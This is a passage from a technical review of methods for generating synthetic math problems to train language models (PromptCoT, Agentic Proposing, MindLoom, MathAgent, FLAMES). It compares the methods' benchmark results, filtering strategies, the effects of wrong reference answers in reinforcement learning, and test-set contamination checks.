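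| Source of problems | 1.5B: MATH sample | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 7B: MATH sample | 7B: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points | 64.4% | 6.7% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Evolution | 67.4% | 10.0% | 77.4% | 16.7% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 63.8% | 13.3% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| NuminaMath | 69.0% | 16.7% | 81.8% | 20.0% |
| PromptCoT | 78.4% | 26.7% | 84.0% | 26.7% |

PromptCoT's lead over NuminaMath on AIME is only three problems for the smaller student and two for the larger. The 500-problem MATH sample gives firmer evidence, at least for the smaller student, which solved 47 more problems with PromptCoT, while the larger student solved only 11 more.

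The teacher model answered 48.9% of PromptCoT's problems correctly, compared with 65.9% of the evolved ones and 73.2% of the key-point ones. Some of that difference may come from flawed problems rather than hard ones. The low accuracy also suggests that many of the solutions PromptCoT's student models were trained on were wrong, yet these models performed best.

### PromptCoT 2.0: learning better rationales

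In the original method, the generator learned from whatever rationales the three models happened to write. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, improve the rationales during training. They alternate between two models, both based on Qwen2.5-32B. The rationale model sees a human-written problem with its concepts and proposes eight rationales. The problem generator, which has to work from the concepts alone, supplies the probabilities for scoring them:

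$$R = \log p(z \mid c) + \log p(x \mid z, c)$$

Suppose one rationale recommends combining the concepts into something hard. It is easy to think of (−10) but doesn't lead to the problem (−120), so it might score −130. Another quotes the finished problem, which is very hard to guess from the concepts (−125) but leads straight to the problem (−5), so it also scores −130. A third builds the problem up in plausible steps and scores −80 (−50 and −30). The rationale model trains on the best of the eight and then writes a new rationale for each problem. The generator trains on those, and the cycle repeats.

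This score measures how well a rationale explains an existing human-written problem. It doesn't directly reward difficulty or correctness in new problems, so the generator must learn both from the competition problems it trains on.

One printed example is to find the greatest possible perimeter of the polygon formed when a plane cuts a unit cube without passing through a corner. The rationale compares a square with a regular hexagon and gives the hexagon's perimeter, 3√2 or about 4.24, as the answer. But the plane *x* + *y* = 0.99 also avoids the corners, and it cuts out a rectangle with a perimeter of about 4.80. The perimeter keeps growing as the plane approaches *x* + *y* = 1, which is excluded because it passes through corners, so the problem seems to have no maximum. The rationale connects the concepts well enough, but that doesn't guarantee the mathematics is sound.

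Zhao and colleagues generated 4.77 million problems, three quarters of them in mathematics and the rest in programming. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote the solutions. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.1% on AIME 2024, 65.6% on AIME 2025 and 46.5% on the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

Zhao and colleagues only partly controlled for the teacher. They had GPT-OSS-120B solve the problems in OpenThoughts3, a mixture of human-written and synthetic problems, and a student trained on the result scored 37.3% on AIME 2025. That is 28.3 points below PromptCoT 2.0, but OpenThoughts3 has only a quarter as many examples. Training on the same problems with their original solutions, from QwQ-32B, gave 59.4%, so switching the teacher from QwQ-32B to GPT-OSS-120B lowered the score by 22.1 points. QwQ-32B's solutions were about twice as long,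 which may be part of the reason.

In an ablation without the alternating training, the student scored 59.0% on AIME 2025 and 41.3% on HMMT, so refining the rationales added 6.6 and 5.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues also trained stronger students on the students' own attempts, using direct preference optimisation, which makes successful attempts more likely relative to failed ones. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 85.0% to 89.8% on AIME 2025. The training used no teacher's solutions, but GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reference answers to the synthetic problems by majority vote. Of the 8,137 mathematics problems in this run, 4,804 came from an existing collection, DeepScaleR, and 3,333 from PromptCoT 2.0. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the DeepScaleR problems alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic ones helped.

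### Agentic Proposing: selecting skills and discarding them

PromptCoT's generator has to use the concepts it receives, even if they don't fit together. *Agentic Proposing* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent that can drop concepts that don't fit. The agent works with a library of skills that a larger model extracts from problems and texts. Each entry records a skill's purpose, how to build a problem with it, how it affects difficulty and which software tools might help.

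The agent drafts a problem from several skills, checks it, revises it and submits a final version. It can run code as it works. It can also remove a skill that causes trouble, which it did in 14.5% of cases. With this option, 82.3% of its problems were valid, compared with 68.7% without it.

The agent first imitates a larger model's work and then trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a finished problem $q$ is

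$$r = V(q)\left(R_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{I}[\rho(q) > 0]\;\lambda\,(1-\rho(q))\right)$$

$V(q)$ is 1 for a valid problem and 0 otherwise, and $\rho(q)$ is a test solver's success rate. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the solver ever succeeds and 0 otherwise. If $R_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, a valid problem with a success rate of 25% has a reward of 1.75, and one with a rate of 75% has a reward of 1.25. The reward is 1 for a valid problem that the solver never solves and 0 for an invalid problem.

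Three large models each try to solve the problem and vote on whether it is well posed, and one of them then reviews the result. At least two must approve the problem, and their answers must agree unless the reviewer can explain the discrepancy. This committee agreed with human experts on 98 of 100 samples.

A valid problem can still fail to connect the skills it combines. One printed example combines advanced skills from analysis, sequences and algebra. A function *f* satisfies *f*(0) = 0 and |*f*′(*t*)| ≤ |*f*(*t*)|, and the differences between its values at successive whole numbers approach a limit *c*. The first draft required *c* to be positive, but the other conditions force *f* to be zero everywhere. The agent detected this contradiction and changed the task to proving that *c* = 0. The final version also requires the solver to verify a property of the polynomial *x* − 1 and use it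 in the proof, although *c* = 0 follows immediately from *f* being zero, without the polynomial.

For the main experiment, Jiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems from each source. Training used only the problems and their final answers, so no dataset could benefit from having better-written solutions. The table shows some of the results, based on 64 attempts at each test problem. The average also includes AMO-Bench, another set of competition problems.

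| Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.7% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| MetaMath | 44.6% | 43.5% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| WizardMath | 44.8% | 44.0% | 27.8% | 31.0% |
| PromptCoT | 50.1% | 47.3% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| DeepMath (human-written) | 51.2% | 48.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| PromptCoT 2.0 | 50.9% | 48.5% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Agentic Proposing | 53.6% | 51.2% | 36.5% | 38.3% |

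Training on MetaMath's problems made this student worse. The student already solved 85% to 89% of the samples that Jiao and colleagues checked, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve. Agentic Proposing beat PromptCoT 2.0 by 2.3 points on average. The comparison excludes the teacher's solutions but doesn't control for answer quality. Only Agentic Proposing's problems went through the three-model committee, so some of its lead may come from fewer wrong answers.

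Jiao and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write the training problems. When they asked it only for the hardest valid problems it could write on given topics, the student averaged 32.8%, worse than with no training. Giving GPT-5.2 the skill library raised this to 34.6%, and having it draft, check and revise raised it to 36.4%. Evidently, asking a strong model for hard problems isn't enough to get useful ones.

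A second experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter student on 11,000 mathematics and programming problems. The student scored 91.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for PromptCoT 2.0. This comparison is much weaker, because the scores for the untrained model and all the rival datasets match those in *PromptCoT 2.0* to the decimal. The earlier scores came from preference optimisation and 16 attempts per test problem, whereas Jiao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and 64 attempts. They seem to have copied the earlier scores. If so, the 1.8-point lead could come from the training method rather than the problems.

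### MindLoom: recovering the moves from a solution

A worked solution contains the connections between the parts of a problem, since each step uses the results of earlier ones. *MindLoom* (Shen, Guo et al., 2026) takes solutions apart from the end to recover these connections as reusable *thought modes*.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. For the bags to match, Bob must return a ball of the colour he received. Two of his six balls are that colour, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3.

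DeepSeek V3.2 starts from the last step of the solution and writes a question that needs nothing else. Bob's bag has six balls, two of them in colour X, and the task is to find the probability that he draws X. The model then makes the question harder in stages:

1. It asks for the probability that the bags match, not the probability of drawing X.
2. It removes the hint that Bob must return colour X.
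3. It removes the description of the six balls in his bag.
4. It arrives at the original problem, with no hints left.

The answer is 1/3 at every stage, but the solver has to work out more each time. For each change, the model records the kind of reasoning it added, the general knowledge required and the details specific to the problem. Shen and colleagues extracted 32,269 such steps from 8,322 solved problems in mathematics, science and other subjects.

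To write a new problem, the system starts from one of the simplified questions and adds up to three thought modes, usually from other problems. A small retrieval model finds 20 candidates that suit the current question. Each candidate $T$ then receives the score

$$0.65\,\text{sim}(Q, T) + 0.35\,\tanh\!\left(\log\left(1 + \frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)\right)$$

The first term measures how similar the candidate is to the question $Q$. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of the collection that uses the candidate's type of reasoning, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is that type's share of the problems written so far. (A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) For a type that makes up 10% of the collection, the second term adds 0.28 if the type makes up 5% of the new problems and 0.13 if it makes up 20%. The final choice is random, but candidates with higher scores are more likely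 to be chosen.

DeepSeek V3.2 then works the chosen thought mode into the question, or rejects it if the two don't fit. It rejected 31.8% of the attempts, including one to add nested square roots to a simple question about the cosine of an angle in a right triangle. Finally, a model solves each new problem three times, and a judge compares the results with the answer written during generation. Problems with at least one matching solution stay in the dataset.

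Shen and colleagues fine-tuned four student models on 9,230 examples and compared them with students trained on equal amounts of other data. DeepSeek V3.2's solutions to the original problems come closest to a same-teacher control. The table shows AIME 2025 accuracy with one attempt per problem.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
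| Original problems | 26.7% | 36.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 43.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| MindLoom | 40.0% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

MindLoom beat the original problems by three to seven test problems with all four students. Its lead over OpenThoughts3 was at most two problems, and it trailed by one with the smallest student. The control is imperfect because the two datasets cover different subjects. But problems from MATH make up 24% of the full pool behind the control and only 9.5% of the sources of MindLoom's data, so the imbalance should have favoured the control on mathematics. On the larger MATH sample, MindLoom led the original problems by 1.0 to 4.0 points.

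Filtering had the largest effect in the ablations. When Shen and colleagues skipped the solve-and-judge stage, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the MATH sample fell from 91.8% to 58.8%, far below its 89.2% before fine-tuning. Composing problems with randomly chosen thought modes lowered the MATH score by only 1.2 points, but it lowered the AIME score by 10 points (three problems).

### MathAgent: settling the constraints before the wording

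PromptCoT and MindLoom learn connections from existing problems, whereas *MathAgent* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses no seed problems. DeepSeek-V3 writes one list of mathematical concepts and another of requirements such as difficulty, question type and setting. The system picks from both lists and builds a graph, with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as links.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then revises the graph in three roles. The Proposer adds or changes nodes and links. The Critic looks for contradictions, unmet requirements and possible improvements. The Moderator decides which suggestions to follow and when to stop. The model turns the graph into a written problem only after these revisions end.

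In one example, the concept is a saddle surface, and the requirements are medium difficulty, a calculation, a real-world setting and undergraduate level. The Proposer chooses a potato chip with the equation *z* = *x*²/*a*² − *y*²/*b*², trimmed to a disc of radius *R*, and asks for its area. The Critic warns that the integral may be too hard unless *a* = *b*. The Proposer therefore changes the surface to *z* = *c*(*x*² − *y*²), whose area is

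$$\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^R \sqrt{1+4c^2r^2}\; r\,dr\,d\theta = \frac{\pi}{6c^2}\left[(1+4c^2R^2)^{3/2}-1\right]$$

When the coefficients are equal, the steepness depends only on the distance *r* from the centre, which suits a circular edge. When they are unequal, it also depends on direction, and the simple formula no longer applies. A list containing "saddle surface", "disc" and "surface area" would fit both versions. In the next round, the Critic suggests adding group theory, but the Moderator decides that this would distract from the problem and stops.

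DeepSeek-V3 writes the final solutions, and a judge model removes samples with faulty logic or mismatched answers. Yu, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on 1,000 MathAgent problems and compared the results with those from LIMO and s1K, two small problem sets selected for quality. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 after training on MathAgent, 27.5% after LIMO and 25.0% after s1K. Its average across eight tests, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, was 63.9% with MathAgent, 59.5% with LIMO and 60.3% with s1K.

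These scores depend on the solutions as well as the problems. The solutions in s1K were generated by DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning tends to be very long. Training was limited to 4,096 tokens per example, so many of those solutions were probably cut short.

### The same solutions for every dataset

To separate the two effects, Yu, Rao and colleagues discarded the existing solutions, had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solve every problem in each dataset once, and kept all the results. They also added a random sample from NuminaMath and problems from Magpie, which uses a general instruction to make a model write problems, with no seeds or plan. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are averages over the same eight tests.

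| Training problems | Number | Original solutions | Same teacher for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| NuminaMath | 1,000 | – | 41.1% |
| Magpie | 1,000 | – | 41.5% |
| s1K | 1,000 | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| LIMO | 800 | 44.6% | 43.2% |
| MathAgent | 1,000 | 48.4% | 45.4% |

MathAgent stays ahead, but its lead over LIMO shrinks from 3.8 points to 2.2, so somewhat more than half of the original advantage seems to come from the problems and the rest from the solutions. The choice of problems clearly matters, since the best set beats the worst by 4.3 points. But even a random sample from NuminaMath raises the untrained student's score by 2.9 points, compared with 7.2 for MathAgent.

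Magpie is the most informative comparison because its problems were also written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A stronger problem-writing model therefore can't explain MathAgent's 3.9-point lead, though MathAgent's own check may have removed some faulty problems. Ablations with the same teacher suggest that revising the plan matters most. Problems written without a graph gave 42.4%, those written from a graph drafted in one pass gave 43.1%, and those from the full process gave 45.4%.

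The comparison uses only one student model and reports only the averages, so it can't show whether the better problems help on AIME in particular. It also leaves out MetaMath, WizardMath, KPMath and PromptCoT. MathAgent's problems may be better than a random sample of competition problems but no better than those of its closest competitors.

Yu, Rao and colleagues also ran a version in which the student learned from its own attempts instead of a teacher's solutions. They used 32,000 problems from each source and started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already averaged 47.4%. Training on NuminaMath raised the average to 47.9%, Magpie to 48.0% and MathAgent to 49.1%. The sources ranked in the same order as before, but with a student that was already extensively trained, MathAgent led Magpie by only 1.1 points.

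## Solving, checking and filtering the new problems

Unlike rephrased problems, evolved and mined problems have only the candidate answers produced by models that try to solve them. If those answers disagree, the problem may be contradictory, or it may be sound but too hard for the teacher model. Most filters do not reliably distinguish these two cases.

### Checking without a known answer

The most common check is a majority vote. In a problem printed by Yu and colleagues, Tonya is in an eating contest with 4-ounce hamburgers, and last year's winner ate 84 ounces. That is 84 / 4 = 21 hamburgers, so she must eat 22 to win. Suppose nobody knew this answer and a teacher solved the problem three times:

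- **22, 21, 22.** The majority answer is 22, which is correct. A stricter rule that requires all three to agree would discard the problem.
- **21, 22, 20.** There is no majority. A pipeline can drop the problem or keep the first solution, which is wrong here.
- **21, 21, 21.** Each attempt divides correctly but forgets that equalling the winner isn't beating him. The wrong answer passes even the strictest vote.

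The third case is realistic, since GPT-3.5-Turbo made this mistake in the solution that Yu and colleagues print. More attempts help only if the mistakes differ. In *WizardMath*, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B solved 48.1% of MATH's test problems with one attempt each and 57.5% with a majority vote over 256 attempts. Going beyond 256 attempts would probably change little.

A reward model can pick the best of several solutions or give some votes more weight than others. With weighted votes, the chosen answer is

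$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[a_i = a]\; s_i$$

where $a_i$ is the answer of the *i*-th solution and $s_i$ is its score. Suppose two solutions that end in 21 score 0.3 and 0.2, and one that ends in 22 scores 0.9. Then 22 wins by 0.9 to 0.5, although it would lose an ordinary vote. Weighting the 256 attempts with WizardMath's process reward model raised accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 61.7%. This can't help if every attempt is wrong.

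A solvability prompt has a model check the problem itself. Seegmiller and colleagues tested a version that tells the model to act as a mathematics teacher and decide whether the text is a math problem and whether the given conditions are enough to solve it. The model may try to solve the problem before answering yes or no. Key-point synthesis has GPT-4 give a score instead. But a model that fails to solve a problem can easily judge the problem flawed when it isn't.

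### Filtering 150,000 problems

Seegmiller and colleagues compared six ways of using these checks on 150,000 problems made with Orca-Math's Suggester and Editor. Their usual teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved each problem three times. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on all the problems each method kept, and then on 45,000 problems from each set, the size of the smallest.

| Problems and solutions kept | Problems | GSM8K | MATH | Average | Average with 45,000 problems |
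|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 82.9% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Judged solvable, solution with the highest reward score | 70,000 | 84.5% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 84.1% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 84.5% | 59.4% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Every problem, first solution | 150,000 | 84.8% | 61.1% | 73.0% | 69.6% |
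| Every problem, majority solution where there is one | 150,000 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% |

The strictest filter gave the lowest average, 3.3 points below the average from using every problem with its first solution. The last row differs from the fourth only in adding 60,000 problems on which no two of the three answers agreed. This raised the average by 1.7 points, even though many of the added solutions must be wrong, since at most one of the three answers to each problem can be correct.

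With 45,000 problems each, all six methods were within 0.7 points of each other. The stricter filters should leave more correct solutions but easier problems, and the two effects may cancel out. On the full set, using the majority solution where possible scored 0.7 points higher than using the first solution. The whole gain came from GSM8K and required three times as many solutions.

These results apply when the number of generated problems is fixed. The experiment doesn't test whether a team that can easily generate more problems could do better by making 500,000 and keeping the 150,000 or so on which all three answers agree. The student also trained longer on the larger sets, because it made five passes through each set.

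### Why strict filters remove hard problems

Suppose the teacher solves a problem correctly with probability $p$ and its three attempts are independent. The chances that all three are correct, and that at least two are, are

$$P_3 = p^3, \qquad P_{\geq 2} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If a model has a $p$ = 0.9 chance of solving an easy problem on each attempt, three independent attempts will all be correct 73% of the time, and at least two will be correct 97% of the time. For a hard problem with $p$ = 0.4, the figures are 6% and 35%. If a dataset had equal numbers of both, requiring three correct answers would leave about eleven easy problems for every hard one.

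Hard problems can also pass with the wrong answer. If every failed attempt at the hard problem makes the same mistake, all three attempts agree on the wrong answer 22% of the time (0.6³). The strict filter then keeps the problem 28% of the time, and 77% of the kept answers are wrong, compared with 60% for a single unfiltered solution. On hard problems where failed attempts share a mistake, the strict filter therefore discards most of the examples and makes the rest less reliable.

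The solvability prompt has a similar bias. Seegmiller and colleagues tried it on 500 human-written test problems from MATH, and it rejected 151 of them (30%). The rejection rate rose from 14% at the easiest of the five levels to 49% at the hardest. The judge was their teacher model, which solves about 84% of MATH, so it must have rejected many problems it could solve. It also rejected 53% of the synthetic problems, but that is only slightly more than its rate for the hardest human-written ones, so it is weak evidence of how many synthetic problems were actually broken.

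Filtering helped MindLoom much more, and its student got far worse without it. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-Math-7B started out weak and could learn from imperfect solutions, whereas MindLoom's student was already strong, so such solutions could do it more harm. But the problems and teachers also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that is the reason.

### Swapping the teacher or the generator

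In another experiment, Seegmiller and colleagues used 50,000 problems and replaced either the problem generator or the teacher with a weaker model.

| Problem generator | Teacher | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 85.1% | 49.3% |

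Using the weaker teacher lowered the MATH score by 7.1 points, while using the different generator lowered it by only 1.5. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the quality of the teacher matters more. However, the replacement teacher solves 51.7% of MATH according to the comparison in *WizardMath*, about 32 points less than the original, while the two generators are probably much closer in ability. A really weak generator might lower the score just as much.

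GSM8K showed the opposite pattern, with scores rising 2.6 points with the weaker teacher and 1.0 with the stronger one. Seegmiller and colleagues offer two reasons: the models differ less on easy problems, and a DeepSeek student may learn more easily from text written by DeepSeek models. If the second reason is right, the strongest teacher isn't always the best one for a given student.

They also replaced the solutions in several published datasets with new ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using one solution for each distinct problem. With MetaMathQA, the student's MATH score rose from 41.6% to 55.8%, even though the number of examples fell from 400,000 to 150,000. With Orca-Math's 200,000 problems, it rose from 42.3% to 52.8%. Much of MetaMath's deficit against WizardMath on MATH may therefore have come from its older teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than its problems.

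### What a student learns from wrong solutions

Unfiltered data can work well partly because a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains many correct steps. Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 7,473 machine-written solutions with wrong final answers, the same as the number of training problems in GSM8K. The model scored 43.6% on the GSM8K test set, compared with 52.2% when trained on correct machine-written solutions and 41.6% when trained on the original human-written ones.

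They use a solution to Tonya's problem as an example of this. The division is correct, and only the last step, adding one hamburger, is missing. A student model that imitates this solution still learns how to convert ounces to a number of hamburgers.

The 2-point lead over the human-written solutions is about 26 test problems. Machine-written text may just be easier to learn from, so the lead doesn't mean that mistakes are useful. The comparison with correct machine-written solutions is fairer, and there training on wrong solutions lowered the score by 8.6 points. Some of that loss may come from the choice of problems, because wrong solutions are more common on problems that are difficult for the teacher model.

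### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the student doesn't see a written solution, so it can't benefit from the correct steps in a faulty one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, attempt *k* at a problem receives the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

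Suppose the reference answer for Tonya's problem is wrongly recorded as 21 instead of 22, and the student answers 22 six times and 21 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two wrong attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones get −0.58, so training pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer active if the student sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. Inactive answers, such as the outdated answers to many broken rewrites, only waste computing time. Wrong answers from a majority vote are more likely to be active, because the student will probably repeat a mistake that the teacher made several times.

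Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all mistakes made by the same model. It scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH sample than a student trained with correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, scores were 1.5 points lower on average.

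The student earned on average 149% more reward with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, because it already tended to make these mistakes. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. They also tested five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more tolerant of errors. With half of the reference answers wrong, all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

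Earlier studies had found reinforcement learning surprisingly tolerant of wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one of these studies and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some were valid alternatives that the official answer omitted, and others were the official answer written in a different form.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report more tolerance for wrong answers. They replaced some reference answers with the student's most frequent wrong answer. In most experiments, up to 30% wrong answers made little difference. Qwen models still improved on mathematics with 70% wrong, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

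The two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest, because a loss of 1.5 points can easily be described as little difference. Some of the answers Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong may also have been correct but written in another form, which would make wrong answers look less harmful than they are. A small share of wrong answers probably lowers the student model's score by a point or two, but the damage from a large share depends heavily on the model.

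Using the student's own majority vote as the reference answer during training is riskier. In an experiment from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer 1 to almost every problem. Its attempts then agreed, so its reward rose, but its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1. A separate, fixed teacher, as in PromptCoT 2.0, can't change this way during training, although most of its attempts can still make the same mistake.

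### Test problems in the training data

Test problems can also leak into generated data. A generator may reproduce test problems it has memorised, and a seed problem may be so similar to a test problem that a small change turns it into that problem.

Most checks look for shared runs of words. Seegmiller and colleagues remove a generated problem if it contains at least 95% of the eight-token runs in a test problem. If each word is one token, a 40-word problem has 33 such runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight of them, which leaves 76%, so the altered copy stays in the data. This check therefore catches little besides exact copies and is likely to miss paraphrases, which change many words at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for any single matching run of eight words. It lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one source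 of leaks and notes that the search misses paraphrases and translations.

WizardMath's check compares meanings instead. For each test problem in GSM8K and MATH, an embedding model retrieved the five most similar evolved problems. GPT-4 then judged the similarity, and the researchers removed the two closest matches. Removing two matches for each of the 6,319 test problems would eliminate at most 12,638 problems, and removing all five would eliminate at most 31,595. The researchers removed 30,000, so they seem to have dropped most of what the search retrieved.

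A search like this returns five matches for every test problem, however different they are, so the 30,000 is not a count of leaked problems. Five may also be too few, because each seed has 30 evolved versions, and if the seed closely resembles a test problem, many of these could too. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a similar rule, which removes the five training problems nearest to each test problem after an earlier check for similar wording.

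Reworded test problems turn up in real training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a search of their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data that found matches for a quarter of the 500-problem MATH sample. Some were Chinese translations, and some of those asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They shared almost no runs of words with the originals. The team removed these problems before training.

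The search combined word overlap, embeddings and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6. To test it, the team altered questions from two non-math benchmarks in 13 ways, including paraphrase and translation. Word overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and embeddings about half. The three methods together found 93% to 97% of the paraphrases but only 65% to 74% of the versions that stated the problem more generally. The judge checks only pairs selected by word overlap or embeddings, so it can't catch what both miss.

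The judge can also count a training problem as a leak if it differs from a test problem only in its numbers or surface details. For data made from GSM8K and MATH seeds, it is hard to decide what counts as a leak, because the method is partly meant to provide practice on such similar problems.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that share a test item's content but not its wording. None of the standard checks they tried removed more than 6.5% of these examples. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. Accuracy on a related test did not change, though the model scored close to chance there. The effect varied between benchmarks,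 and none of the benchmarks they trained on tested mathematics.

Reworded leaks may matter less on MATH than they did on MuSR. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models on exact copies of MATH's test problems. The gains disappeared when it reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text rather than learned the mathematics. But a student trained on generated data might see dozens of variants of a test problem and then face the original, whereas these models memorised the original and then faced variants.

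A safer test uses problems that first appeared after the generator, teacher and student had all finished training. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 because its problems are newer than their student's base model, but AIME supplies only 30 new problems a year.

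## Controlled comparisons of the methods

Researchers have fine-tuned the same student model, Mistral-7B, on datasets from all three families. *WizardMath* lists many of the published scores side by side, and they seem at first to rank the methods.

| Dataset | Family | Teacher | Examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Rewriting | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 395,000 | 77.9% | 28.6% |
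| MathScale | Topic mining | GPT-3.5 | 2 million | 74.8% | 35.2% |
| KPMath-Plus | Topic mining and others | GPT-4 and others | 1.6 million | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| WizardMath, before reinforcement learning | Evolution | GPT-4 | 418,000 | 82.8% | 48.1% |

Differences in the teacher model explain the ranking on MATH about as well as differences in method do. Models trained on either of the two datasets with GPT-4 solutions scored more than 11 points higher than models trained on either of the two with GPT-3.5 solutions. The datasets also differ in size by up to a factor of five, and KPMath-Plus is partly a rewriting dataset because it includes examples from MetaMathQA.

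The same recipe can produce very different scores. *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists an older WizardMath dataset of 96,000 examples, also made with GPT-4. Mistral-7B trained on it scored 81.9% on GSM8K and 33.3% on MATH, and the MATH score was 14.8 points lower than with the newer version. Scores also depend on the model being trained. In the same list, Mistral-7B scored 28.2% on MATH after training on MetaMath's data, while Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, scored 49.5%.

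### Twelve strategies with one teacher

FLAMES holds these factors nearly constant. Seegmiller and colleagues aimed for 150,000 problems from each of twelve strategies, with half from GSM8K seeds and half from MATH seeds where a strategy uses seeds. The same teacher solved every problem once, and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on the results. Paraphrasing, self-verification and FOBAR come from MetaMath, and the Suggester-Editor strategy comes from *Orca-Math*. The other eight work as follows:

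- Few-shot prompting shows the generator some seeds and asks for another problem like them.
- "Ask Me Anything", also from *Orca-Math*, turns a solved problem into a statement and asks new questions about it.
- Iterative composing makes the seed one step of a longer problem.
- Distraction insertion adds an irrelevant detail. In the example from the prompt, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. The new version adds that she sold twice as many in June as in April, but it still asks only about April and May.
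- Question fine-tuning trains a model on problems without solutions, after which it writes new ones with no seed in view.
- The key-concept strategy names the concept behind a seed and writes a new problem about it.
- The seeded key-concept strategy does the same but also shows the generator the seed.
- The taxonomy strategy starts from a list of mathematical subjects, has a model list concepts for each subject, and writes problems about those concepts.

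The average in the table covers the five tests shown.

| Strategy | Family | GSM8K | MATH | CollegeMath | GSM-Plus | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester-Editor | Evolution | 85.3% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 75.9% | 25.2% | 57.4% |
| Iterative composing | Evolution | 86.0% | 59.9% | 38.7% | 75.7% | 24.4% | 56.9% |
| Distraction insertion | Rewriting | 83.3% | 59.4% | 39.6% | 73.5% | 24.7% | 56.1% |
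| Ask Me Anything | Other | 83.2% | 56.4% | 40.0% | 71.4% | 23.7% | 54.9% |
| Self-verification | Rewriting | 82.7% | 57.9% | 38.1% | 71.7% | 23.4% | 54.8% |
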